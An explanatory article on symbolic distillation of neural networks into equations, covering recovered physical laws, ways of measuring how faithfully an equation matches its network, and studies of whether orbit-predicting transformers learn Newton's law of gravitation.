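SymTorch's tutorial *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs* shows how a search can produce a plausible but wrong formula before it finishes. In a run with shortened training of a bottleneck network for springs, PySR's default rule would have picked log(r)·(Δx + 0.71Δy) about 12 percent of the way through the search. The logarithm is close to 1 − 1/r near a distance of 1, where both are zero and rise at the same rate, but at distance 2 it is nearly 40 percent too large. With full training and a longer search, Tan and colleagues obtained (1/r − 0.9995)(1.86Δx + 0.89Δy) + 0.03, which is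 the spring law with its sign reversed. Someone who stopped the short run early and had no known law to compare it with might have reported a logarithmic spring law.

### Solutions from ten data points

Tan and colleagues also distilled their physics-informed networks, which they had trained on ten exact data points and a known differential equation. They trained one on the temperature along a cooling rod, one on a vibrating string and one on a damped oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring as friction slows it. The table compares the distilled equations with the true solutions, whose constants have been worked out.

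| System | True solution | Distilled equation |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(3.142x)·e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(3.142x)·cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x)·cos(2.105t) |
| Oscillator | 1.005·e^(−2t)·cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t)·cos(−19.625t) |

The match is close, but the researchers gave the networks a great deal of help. They supplied the governing equation in every case, so distillation recovered a solution to a known law rather than the law itself. For heat and waves, training also penalised departures from the starting state, sin(πx), which is one of the two factors in the solution. The networks still had to learn how that state changes over time and estimate one unknown constant, and they did both well. For example, the distilled equation gave the rod's diffusivity as 0.201, compared with a true value of 0.200.

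For the oscillator, the researchers fixed the friction and stiffness in advance. These determine both the decay rate and the frequency, so the 2.000 in the distilled equation follows from values they had supplied. The equation lacks the shift of 0.100 in the cosine, and its slightly low frequency partly compensates. Tan and colleagues reported the formula of complexity 13 for all three systems. By their count, the heat and wave solutions need exactly 13, but adding the shift to the oscillator's formula would bring it to 15.

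*Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that symbolic regression exactly recovered a simple finite volume scheme for the heat equation from a graph network trained to learn it. A finite volume scheme is a method for simulating quantities such as heat by dividing space into cells and calculating the flow between neighbouring cells.

### Newton's law from the Solar System

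In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) moved from invented particles to 31 real bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They took 33 years of positions and velocities at half-hour intervals from NASA's HORIZONS service and trained on the first 30. HORIZONS supplies orbits computed by fitting a model of gravity to observations. The data therefore describe the real Solar System, but they are much cleaner than telescope readings and already obey the known law closely.

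The team built a good deal of Newton's mechanics into the network:

- For each pair of bodies, one small network computed a force on one body, and the program applied the opposite force to the other. This is Newton's third law.
- The program added up the forces on each body and divided by an adjustable number, which played the role of the body's mass. This is Newton's second law.
- The network received only the displacements between bodies, so it could not treat one region of space differently from another.
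- Random rotations during training discouraged it from treating one direction differently from another.

The adjustable number for each body also went into the force function. The design therefore assumed that the same property makes a body hard to accelerate and determines its pull on others. That is true for gravity but not for electric charges.

The team did not supply the masses, the gravitational constant or the formula for the force. Training found masses that were off by 9.1 percent on average. For the search, the team gave PySR 500 examples of the learned force, the four operations of arithmetic and the distance between the bodies as an extra input. PySR tried more than a hundred million formulas, and the one with the highest score was

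F = −G·M₁M₂·**r**/r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies. This is Newton's inverse-square law of gravitation, since one of the three powers of r only cancels the length of **r**.

The formula also predicted better than the network it came from. The network's accelerations were off by only about 0.2 percent, but these errors built up from one half-hour step to the next, and its orbits began to deviate after several months. Newton's formula gave more accurate orbits even with the network's imperfect masses. When the team replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell to 1.6 percent, and the predictions became as good as those of Newton's law with the correct masses.

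Even with the correct law, some of the estimated masses were inaccurate. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it can be inferred from orbits only through the body's pull on something else.

### What the successes have in common

All of these laws are short. Tan and colleagues limited their force formulas to a complexity of 25, and Lemos and colleagues limited theirs to 40, both well above what the correct laws required. These tests don't show what distillation would return if the true law were too long for the search.

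The researchers also supplied suitable variables. In the SymTorch tutorial, the message function has 12 inputs, including velocities, but the search receives only seven: two displacements, the distance, two charges and two masses. These suit the tutorial's four laws, but the search could not find a force that depends on velocity, such as friction. When Tan and colleagues let a network choose its own coordinates for the chaotic Lorenz system, the distilled equations no longer looked like the original ones.

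A separate group also chose variables that suited the answer. Kalabalık, Çağlar and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks*, studied the Axilrod-Teller interaction, a weak force among three atoms that no sum of pairwise forces can reproduce. Its energy depends on the sides and angles of the triangle that the atoms form:

V = ν(1 + 3cosθ₁cosθ₂cosθ₃)/(r₁₂r₂₃r₃₁)³

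The team gave the network the formula for kinetic energy and trained it to learn V from accelerations. Its inputs were the three sides of the triangle and the cosines of the three angles. Distillation recovered the whole expression, including the constant ν. The three sides already fix the triangle's shape, so the angles add no information, but they keep the formula short. If the law were written in terms of sides alone, each cosine would become a fraction with several terms.

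The architectures also resembled the known laws, and the search did badly without that help. Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa directly on the raw data from a simulation of six particles to find a formula for the acceleration of particle 2. The formula it returned fitted poorly and contained coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6 but not of particle 2. Tan and colleagues note that transformers, the general-purpose networks behind language models, have also learned to predict planetary orbits without yielding Newton's law.

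These successes are good evidence that distillation can work when researchers know roughly what kind of law to expect, but much weaker evidence that it would find an unfamiliar kind of law. However, scientists may face partly known laws more often than completely unknown ones, and Kalabalık and colleagues' results suggest that partial knowledge can help a lot. In a simulation loosely modelled on argon, the network missed the three-body force because that force was about a fifth of the network's typical error in learning the much stronger pairwise force. When the team supplied the exact pairwise force, the network learned the three-body force with a typical error 80 times smaller than the force itself.

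## How far can the equation differ from the network?

Researchers who already know the true law can compare a distilled equation with it directly. Otherwise, the first evidence for the equation is its fidelity to a network that predicts well. Measured fidelity depends on which inputs the researchers try, whether they look at the average or the worst result, and whether they compare one step of a calculation or thousands.

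### Measuring the gap

The most common measure is the average difference between the network's and the equation's outputs on typical inputs. An average can hide rare failures. Suppose an equation differs from its network by 0.1 percent on 999 test inputs and by 100 percent on one. The average difference is only about 0.2 percent, but that one input might be the case that matters most, such as two planets about to collide.

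Worst-case error is the largest difference over a stated range of inputs. Random sampling can easily miss the worst input, so the true maximum may be higher than the largest difference found. Out-of-distribution error is the difference on inputs outside the range or conditions of the training data. If the equation describes how a system changes over time, researchers can also measure the error after many steps, with the network and the equation each continuing from its own previous output.

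Networks that sort inputs into categories need other measures. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. They measured agreement, the share of inputs on which both networks give the same top answer. They also measured the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two networks give to every possible answer. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 51 percent and the student gives it 99 percent, the two agree, but the divergence is large.

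Two networks can agree often even if neither was trained to imitate the other. If one is right on 75 percent of inputs and the other on 95 percent, they must agree on at least 70 percent. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second teacher independently and distilled a student from it in the same way. If both students match the first teacher equally well, they probably do so because all of them predict well. The same control would suit equations. An equation should match the network it was distilled from better than it matches another network trained separately on the same data. If it doesn't, the agreement reflects the data more than anything particular to that network.

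The size of the region also matters. Tan and colleagues compared SymTorch's local formulas, which describe a network only near a chosen input, with LIME, a standard method that fits a weighted sum of the inputs. For one person in a census dataset, the formula came close to the network's probabilities at the chosen input, with a KL divergence of 0.04 against LIME's 0.38. Across the surrounding region, the formula gave the same category as the network only 32 percent of the time, no better than LIME, and its probabilities were much further off. On California house prices, the formulas beat LIME at all five inputs tested, but R² was negative at three of them, meaning that the network's average output for the region would have been a more accurate guess.

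### Outside the training data

A simplified version of a network can seem faithful on familiar inputs but behave differently from the network on unfamiliar ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. The task was to pick the closing bracket that matched one opened at least ten positions earlier. They then compressed the signals that determine which earlier positions the network uses.

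Reduced to four dimensions, the simplified network matched nearly all of the original's predictions on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified version often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

Another simplification, which forced the network to use a single earlier position at each step, erred in the opposite direction. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original network, which was right about 75 percent of the time. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between the simplified and original versions of larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be wider where the model had to use one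 feature precisely, as in matching brackets.

Distillation carries a similar risk, although none of these simplifications was a formula. Symbolic regression keeps the terms that most reduce the error in a sample, much as the compression kept the directions that varied most in a sample of inputs. Both methods can drop a feature that barely matters in the sample, even if the network relies on it for other inputs.

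Fidelity out of distribution is easier to test than accuracy, because it requires only running the network and the equation on new inputs, whereas accuracy requires new measurements.

### After many steps

Small errors in a rate of change can have very different effects over time. Take a weight on a spring whose true acceleration is −x, where x is its displacement, and release it from x = 1. Two candidate equations are slightly wrong:

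- Equation A gives an acceleration of −x + 0.01v, where v is the velocity. Along the true path, its error is never more than 0.01.
- Equation B gives −x + 0.03, so its error is always 0.03.

A has the smaller error in acceleration. But its extra term pushes the weight in the direction it is already moving, so each swing is a little larger than the last. After 50 swings the weight travels almost five times as far as it should. The error in B only shifts the centre of the motion, and the predicted position is never off by more than 0.06.

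*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) reports a similar reversal for a simulated magnet floating above a coil, with a controller that tries to hold it at a target height. The team trained a network to predict the magnet's rate of change, then distilled it into candidate formulas. A formula of complexity 30 matched the network's rates best, but one of complexity 23 did better when the team simulated whole trajectories and compared them with the recorded ones.

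Kötz and colleagues therefore chose formulas by their trajectory error. That is sensible if the formula has to predict the magnet, but the score then measures accuracy against the recorded trajectories rather than fidelity to the network's rates. To measure fidelity after many steps, the team would have had to compare the formula's trajectories with the network's.

### Searching for the worst case

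In the magnet study, the team searched for inputs that would make the system break a safety requirement. One requirement was roughly that whenever the magnet strays from its target height, it must return within two seconds and stay close for another second. Trying random inputs can take many experiments, so the team instead used optimal control, which calculates the sequence of inputs that best achieves a stated goal, in this case causing a failure.

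The method first turns the requirement into a number called robustness, which is positive if the system meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For example, if the magnet must stay below a height of 3, robustness is the smallest value of 3 minus the height over the path. A path that peaks at 2.8 scores 0.2, and one that peaks at 3.1 scores −0.1.

A solver then treats the inputs and the magnet's state at every time step as unknowns. The distilled equation ties each state to the next, and the solver adjusts all the unknowns together to minimize robustness. The formula lets the solver calculate exactly how a small change in any input would affect the result. Minimums and maximums have sharp corners that would disrupt this calculation, so the team replaced them with smooth approximations.

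Finally, the team ran the resulting inputs on the system itself. If the system also failed, the search ended. Otherwise, the equation had been wrong, so the team added the new trajectory to the data, retrained the network and distilled it again. In one successful case, the solver predicted a robustness of −2.13, and the system's actual robustness was −2.014. For two of the three requirements, the method consistently found a failure within four rounds. For the third, it found one in six of ten runs.

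This search looks for failures of the system, not for the largest gap between the equation and the network. An auditor could adapt it by setting the solver to maximise the difference between their outputs. Kötz and colleagues did not try this, and they warn that including the network would make the problem much harder to solve. The solver also searches locally, so it could miss a large gap.

The method is also currently better at exposing false alarms than missed dangers. If the equation predicts a failure that never happens, the experiment reveals the mistake. But if distillation has smoothed away a dangerous behaviour, the solver can't find it from the equation.

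### Replacing several parts

Errors also build up when equations replace several parts of a network. Suppose the network computes g(f(x)), and the equations f̂ and ĝ replace f and g. Then

total error ≤ L × (error of f̂) + (error of ĝ)

where L is the most that g can magnify a difference in its input. If each equation is off by at most 0.01 and g magnifies differences up to fivefold, the total error can reach 0.06. There is a further catch. The researcher fitted ĝ to the outputs of f, but it now receives the outputs of f̂, which may lie outside the range where anyone checked it.

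In a particle network, errors also add up across neighbours. With 100 neighbours, an error of 0.01 in every message adds up to 1 if all the errors point the same way, but typically to only about 0.1 if they are random and independent. The forces from particles on opposite sides often cancel, so a modest total error can be large compared with the net force.

Tan and colleagues measured this build-up in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They replaced some of its feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, with formulas in compressed variables. They judged the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The original model's perplexity was 10.79. The table gives the increase for the formulas and for two comparisons, one that compressed the signals but kept the original layers and one that removed the layers.

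| Layers affected | Formulas | Compression only | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from compression, because replacing a layer with formulas usually raises perplexity about as much as compression alone. When they tested the 28 layers one at a time, the formulas added less than 0.07 to the increase from compression in 25 of them. However, compressing the second layer raised perplexity by 4.8, while replacing it with formulas raised it by 1,982.

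The small losses elsewhere are weak evidence of fidelity. Removing the least important layer entirely caused a loss of only 0.57, and replacing it with formulas caused a loss of 0.44, so the formulas recovered about a fifth of its contribution. For seven and ten layers, the formulas had much lower perplexity than compression alone. Formulas that exactly reproduced the compressed layers would have had the same perplexity, so these must have been computing something different.

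The increase in perplexity also grew faster than the number of layers replaced. Replacing each of the ten layers on its own raised perplexity by 0.44 to 0.59, or about 4.9 in total, but replacing them all together raised it by 19.7. Some of the difference arises because perplexity is an exponential measure, but even on a logarithmic scale, the combined increase was more than twice the sum of the separate ones. The team had fitted each layer's formulas with the other layers intact, so none were fitted to the distorted signals that the other layers' formulas produced.

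### Scoring the parts one by one

The formal definition of symbolic fidelity in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* first sets aside connections whose curves contribute almost nothing. The user then declares a symbolic language, which consists of a list of basic functions, a limit J on how many of them a formula may use, and a tolerance ε. Formulas may stretch and shift the basic functions. A curve counts as expressible if some formula in the language satisfies

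typical difference from the curve ≤ ε × standard deviation of the curve

over the values that actually reach that connection. The "typical difference" is the square root of the average squared difference. The score is the share of the remaining connections that pass. A tolerance of 0.1 requires an R² of at least 0.99, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires at least 0.9999.

The score depends heavily on these choices. For the same ordinary Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, trained to predict the strength of concrete, the median symbolic fidelity was 0 percent with one basic function and a tolerance of 0.01, and 83 percent with three functions and a tolerance of 0.1. The choice of dictionary can also favour one method over another, because a network trained with sines and logarithms will tend to do well on a test that allows those functions.

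A useless model can get a perfect score. In one test, the smallest networks failed to learn 2·sin(x)·cos(y). The new method left them with no active connections, and they scored 100 percent by convention.

A model of three species in a food chain gives a subtler example. The true system is chaotic, so tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially, at a rate of 0.00814 per unit of time, or about tenfold every 280 units. With strong pressure towards short formulas, networks had a median symbolic fidelity of 100 percent at the strict tolerance with three functions, but their median growth rate was almost exactly zero. Each curve matched a formula, but together the curves typically described a system without chaos. Ordinary networks had a lower symbolic fidelity, 88 percent, but their median growth rate of 0.00666 was much closer to the true value.

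### What a short formula leaves out

Sometimes a formula captures only part of what a network has learned. Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026), in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, add a correction for the rest. They distil each learned function in a graph neural network separately, and in their "residual" mode they use

network's function ≈ formula + Wx + b

Here x stands for the function's inputs, and W and b are numbers trained to correct for what the formula missed. The correction is a weighted sum, so it's easy to calculate, but its inputs can be internal signals with no obvious physical meaning. It can also contain far more numbers than the formula.

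The loss of accuracy from removing such detail is clearest in their hardest problem, predicting how strongly molecules bind to metal surfaces. With all the corrections, the distilled model kept 1,912 coefficients and correction terms and had a test error of 0.23 electronvolts (eV), a unit of energy. Penalizing the corrections reduced the count to 801 and raised the error to 0.27 eV.

That is still far too long to read, so the team compressed the model into a formula with two main components. Over the whole dataset, the error rose from 0.21 to 0.66 eV. Symbolic regression on averaged features, without any network, had an error of 0.69 eV, so the readable formula kept only about 6 percent of the longer model's advantage over symbolic regression. A 30-component version reduced the error to about 0.47 eV, but a reader would have to make sense of all 30.

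More corrections did not always reduce the test error. For the energy released when small molecules dissolve in water, correcting only the worst-fitting part of the network gave a test error of 1.16 kilocalories per mole, while correcting every part gave 1.40.

These errors measure the models' accuracy against the data, not how closely the formulas follow the network, although Yao and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between fidelity and complexity. The team also refitted the coefficients to the data after inserting the formulas.

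In other problems, the search fails to find a useful formula. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) tested how well programs could count a polynomial's real roots from its coefficients. For quadratics, PySR found the textbook rule, based on b² − 4ac, in two of five trials and averaged 97 percent accuracy. For cubics, it reached 94 percent, but with a complicated formula instead of the known rule. For quartics, where the highest power is x⁴, its accuracy fell to 47 percent, while neural networks reached 97.5 percent.

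These searches show that a network can predict well where a practical search finds no readable rule, even though mathematicians have exact tests for quartics. They don't prove that distillation would fail, because they used the raw coefficients, not a network's outputs, and had a fixed computing budget.

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub distilled a network for quintics, polynomials whose highest power is x⁵, into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree agreed with the network on 98.9 percent of new cases, but both had received 63 features that the researchers designed by hand. One feature, the number of times the polynomial's value changes sign from one peak or trough to the next, accounted for 97.5 percent of the importance in the distilled tree. A separate tree that received only the raw coefficients was right just 60 percent of the time. Because the researchers had supplied the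 key concept, the high agreement between the distilled tree and the network is not evidence that a network working from raw coefficients uses the same rule.

### When the equation is better than the network

The polynomial study also shows why a correct rule can be a poor description of a network. The networks had trained on coefficients between −10 and 10, and when the researchers tested them on coefficients up to ten times larger, the networks' accuracy on quartics fell from 95 to 83 percent. Decision trees that received the exact mathematical quantities remained perfectly accurate. A rule that is always right agrees with a network only where the network is right, so the rule's fidelity falls as the network gets worse.

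Tan and colleagues found a similar reversal for the chaotic Lorenz system. Their network learned from ten mixed measurements along one long trajectory. On that trajectory, the network's mean squared error in the rates of change was 8.2, compared with 15.5 for the distilled equations. Their error fell to 12.5 after the team retrained the surrounding layers. All three errors were tiny compared with the variance of about 8,600. On 200 new trajectories from random starting points, both versions with equations had substantially lower errors than the network.

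Tan and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted its single training trajectory, learning piecemeal rules that did not generalise. It did just as well on a later stretch of that trajectory that was left out of training, so it had not simply memorised the data. Perhaps the new starting points led to regions that the long trajectory rarely or never visited. Simple products of variables, which the search favoured, are a better guess in those regions than a patchwork of straight pieces.

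But the distilled equations differ from the Lorenz equations by more than a linear change of coordinates. The Lorenz equations multiply at most two variables together, and such a change can't alter that, but the distilled equations include products of three, such as −0.01x₁x₂². The distilled equations still predict new trajectories better than the network does, even though they are not the true law and match the network less closely than they could.

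The same tension arises when one network is trained to imitate another. Stanton and colleagues point out that a student network can outperform its teacher only if it copies the teacher imperfectly. When they distilled an image classifier into a network with the same architecture, more training examples made the student agree with its teacher more often but made it less accurate. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which was more accurate than a single one, agreement and accuracy rose together. Copying helps when the teacher is more accurate than the student would be if trained alone, but copying the teacher's mistakes reduces the student's accuracy.

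Later results are mixed on whether closer copies perform better. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students never matched their teachers completely, but on small datasets the closer copies tended to gain more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between agreement with the teacher and the student's performance. Fidelity therefore needs to be measured separately from task performance.

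A distilled equation that generalises better than its network may be better science. Lemos and colleagues' version of Newton's law predicted orbits better than the network that produced it, and Cranmer and colleagues' dark matter formula outperformed its network outside the training data. But the more an equation improves on its network, the less we can learn from it about what the network will do, which makes it less useful as a check.

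Which failing matters depends on whether people intend to use the network or the equation. If they plan to keep using the network, for example to control a machine, an equation that behaves sensibly in unfamiliar conditions could give false reassurance about the network. If they plan to publish the equation as a law, the network's mistakes no longer matter, but the equation needs its own tests against data, because the network's successes aren't evidence for it. The inputs where the equation and the network differ most are a good place to start, because at least one of the two must be wrong there.

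## What if the network predicts well but has learned no single law?

Sometimes a network predicts almost perfectly, but distillation returns formulas that make no physical sense. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a much-debated example, a transformer trained on planetary orbits. Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict them well, but Newton's law of gravitation also explained why they are ellipses. The paper tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

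### Ten million solar systems

The team simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's mass, and only the star's gravity acted on each planet. For each system, the team recorded positions up to 1,000 times, either a week or six months apart. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, much as a language model has a token for each common word. The training data totaled 20 billion tokens.

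A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict each position of a planet from the earlier ones. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on systems outside its training data. At 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved. The transformer had no mechanics built into it, unlike the graph networks that Lemos and colleagues used to recover Newton's law.

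### The inductive bias probe

In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its current state, which consists of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. A network that works from this state should treat two planets in nearly the same state alike, whatever new quantity it is learning to predict. The inductive bias probe tests this in five steps:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a randomly weighted sum of its six numbers.
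2. Calculate this quantity for one point in each of 100 orbits, and fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new task.
3. Repeat with new random weights until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Give every copy the same new inputs, and measure how similar its predictions are for each pair of inputs.
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

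For inputs x₁ and x₂, the similarity is

−average over the copies of (prediction for x₁ − prediction for x₂)²

The probe tests whether the network groups inputs as the oracle does. It does not score accuracy, because 100 examples allow many reasonable extrapolations. If the groupings match, a plot of the network's similarities against the oracle's follows a 45-degree line. The transformer's plot did not follow that line, and the transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

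Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a network might instead learn only what it needs to make its predictions. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move, which requires only enough information about the board to work out which moves are legal. Nearly all the predicted moves were legal. When the team fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, its output was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board.

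However, a poor probe score doesn't mean that a network lacks useful information about the state. The transformer trained to predict Othello moves had no better probe scores than an untrained one, but this training raised its accuracy at a new task, judging which player had more tiles on the board, from 75 to 96 percent.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested directly whether the transformer had learned gravity. They first fine-tuned it on the planets of our solar system, using the true force at 1 percent of the points. It predicted the force at the other points poorly.

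For the distillation, they used a larger set of simulated systems, each with one star and one planet. They fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 systems and two points from each of another 1,000. They tested it on other points from those 1,000 systems, choosing ones whose states closely resembled the training examples. PySR then searched for a formula for the predicted force in terms of the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r. The formula could use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials, sines and cosines, and could have a complexity of up to 20, compared with eight for Newton's m₁m₂/r².

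The team ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, and each gave a different formula. Three of them were:

F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂)

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))

The cosine formulas do not contain the distance. The one with m₁ is practically constant because no planet in the simulations has more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass. With m₁ in solar masses, it gives about 0.54 for every planet.

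Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. All five samples came from the same pool of test systems and the same fine-tuned network, which computes one fixed function. The five formulas more likely differ because no formula of the permitted length fits that function well, so chance determines which poor fit the search returns. The published list omits the formulas' errors, so readers can't tell how closely any of them matches the network. A simple check would be to test each formula on the other four samples. If each fits those about as well as its own, the samples do not follow different laws.

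### What the oracle control rules out

The failure could have had a mundane cause, such as too few points, unsuitable operators or too short a search. Vafa and colleagues therefore distilled an oracle using the same test points and search settings as for the transformer. The oracle predicted the force at each test point from the forces at the two training points with the most similar true states. PySR recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

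Without this control, the strange formulas would be weak evidence about the transformer, because the search might have produced nonsense from any model. The control shows that the search can find the law when the force predictions are as good as the oracle's. It doesn't show how large the errors can get before the search fails. One could test this by adding errors as large as the transformer's to the true forces and searching again. If PySR failed on those too, the strange formulas would show only that the transformer predicted forces inaccurately.

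The oracle also received the planet's mass directly, while the transformer did not. A light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass, and for each test system the transformer had only the two training examples from which to learn how that mass affects the force.

Another experiment partly answers this objection. Vafa and colleagues trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, so that both bodies move noticeably and their positions carry information about both masses. Distillation produced F ∝ m₁/e^r, which at least falls with distance but is still not Newton's law.

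### Language models on the same problem

Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. For each of five simulated systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. The prompt said that the planet orbited the sun but called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them did not recover Newton's law. The resulting formulas were simpler than the transformer's, but the team cautions that this may be because they used fewer systems.

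Newton's law would have made the task easy. Within one system the masses stay the same, so the force times r² is constant. At two points in the team's sample prompt, this product is 0.02118 and 0.02119, with the small difference due to rounding in the positions. Dividing 0.0212 by r² would give the force anywhere else on the orbit. This experiment involved no fine-tuning that could have overwritten what the models had already learned.

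Newer language models are much stronger, but good predictions and correct structure still do not always occur together. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), GPT-5.5 recovered the full hidden law for how a material bends different colours of light, yet predicted less well than the benchmark's reference. For atmospheric carbon dioxide, it predicted better than the reference but recovered only the trend.

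### Did fine-tuning erase the law?

The five formulas describe the transformer after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, which could have changed any of its weights. The original network may have had no internal signal for force, or it may have had one that fine-tuning failed to use or destroyed. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know how a network approaches new tasks, so for their purposes an unused signal is also a failure. But an auditor who wants to know how the original network predicts orbits has to tell these possibilities apart.

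Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment with the network's weights frozen. They trained only a linear readout, which predicts the force as a weighted sum of the network's internal signals. The table compares this method with others on 50 test sets from outside the training conditions.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
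|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65 |
| Linear readout of the frozen network | 0.91 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82 |

Internò and colleagues conclude that the original network encoded the force and that fine-tuning overwrote it. After fine-tuning, the signals in the deeper layers were very different from the originals, and speed and distance, though not mass, had become harder to read from them. The team attributes this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system, but it is less convincing for the five formulas, because the systems behind them had stars of many masses.

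The frozen readout didn't yield Newton's law either. The best formula Internò and colleagues distilled from it was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term. They count this as recovering the inverse-square law, but the masses don't multiply the 1/r² term as they should. Another candidate was 1/(1/r + 1.16), which makes gravity grow stronger with distance. Someone who didn't already know Newton's law would have little reason to keep the 0.1/r² and dismiss the rest as noise.

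Fine-tuning a network can also exaggerate how much it had learned beforehand. Internò and colleagues tested a network that poorly predicted the explosion in a supernova simulation. A readout of energy from the frozen network had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values, but full fine-tuning raised this to 0.71. Most of the energy information recovered after fine-tuning probably came from the fine-tuning itself.

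Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, had much less success with frozen readouts. They trained transformers of about the same size to predict orbits, then read out acceleration from four versions that used positions relative to the star. The squared error was about 99 percent of the error from always predicting zero. These networks had trained on 100,000 systems, a hundredth as many as the original transformer had, so they may not have developed the same internal signals. Still, learning to predict orbits does not seem to automatically produce an accessible force signal.

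Christou and colleagues also provide a rough check on the fine-tuning test. They gave one network the true forces during its original training, then fine-tuned it and an ordinary network to predict forces from a few examples. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the predicted direction is exactly right, the network trained on forces averaged 0.28 and the ordinary one 0.34. If training on forces doesn't help a network pass the test, failing it is only weak evidence that a network has no force signal.

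That reasoning assumes that the first network had learned the forces, which is doubtful. On one orbit, similar networks' direct force predictions matched the true direction slightly less well than a single fixed direction did. The comparison also used only one training run of each kind. A better control would be a network shown, before fine-tuning, to compute the correct force.

### Forces or ellipses?

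In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) instead trace the failure to the original training, starting with the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts as a random list of numbers, and nothing in those lists indicates that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear readout of the coordinates from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds in this representation.

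The network's poor map of positions may have made forces harder to learn, but it does not prove that the network couldn't represent forces. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't calculate a force without an accurate map. But the same network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so its later layers must have handled positions far more precisely than the token lists suggest.

The alternative to tokens is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that tokens worked better. One problem is that when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than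 tokens at every training set size they tried.

Even so, the network did not represent forces precisely until the team also shortened its context, the number of past positions it can use. For a short time step Δt, Newtonian mechanics gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

If the star's mass is always the same, two positions are enough to predict the next one, and the acceleration is the only difficult part of the calculation. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it.

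To tell these strategies apart, Liu and colleagues trained linear readouts for two sets of quantities. The first set was the strength and components of the force, and the second was the lengths of the ellipse's axes and a vector for its direction and elongation. The table gives the approximate R² for the best layer.

| Positions in context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

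At intermediate context lengths, the results shifted gradually from one pattern to the other. The long-context networks predicted orbits more accurately, so someone who chose a network by prediction error would have picked one that fits ellipses.

The contrast is clear, but both networks contain a fair amount of information about both sets of quantities. A readout also can't show that the network uses a signal. One could test this by altering the force signal inside the network and checking whether the predicted path bends as it should. Liu and colleagues also did not distil an equation from either network, and they describe extracting laws automatically from general-purpose networks as an open problem.

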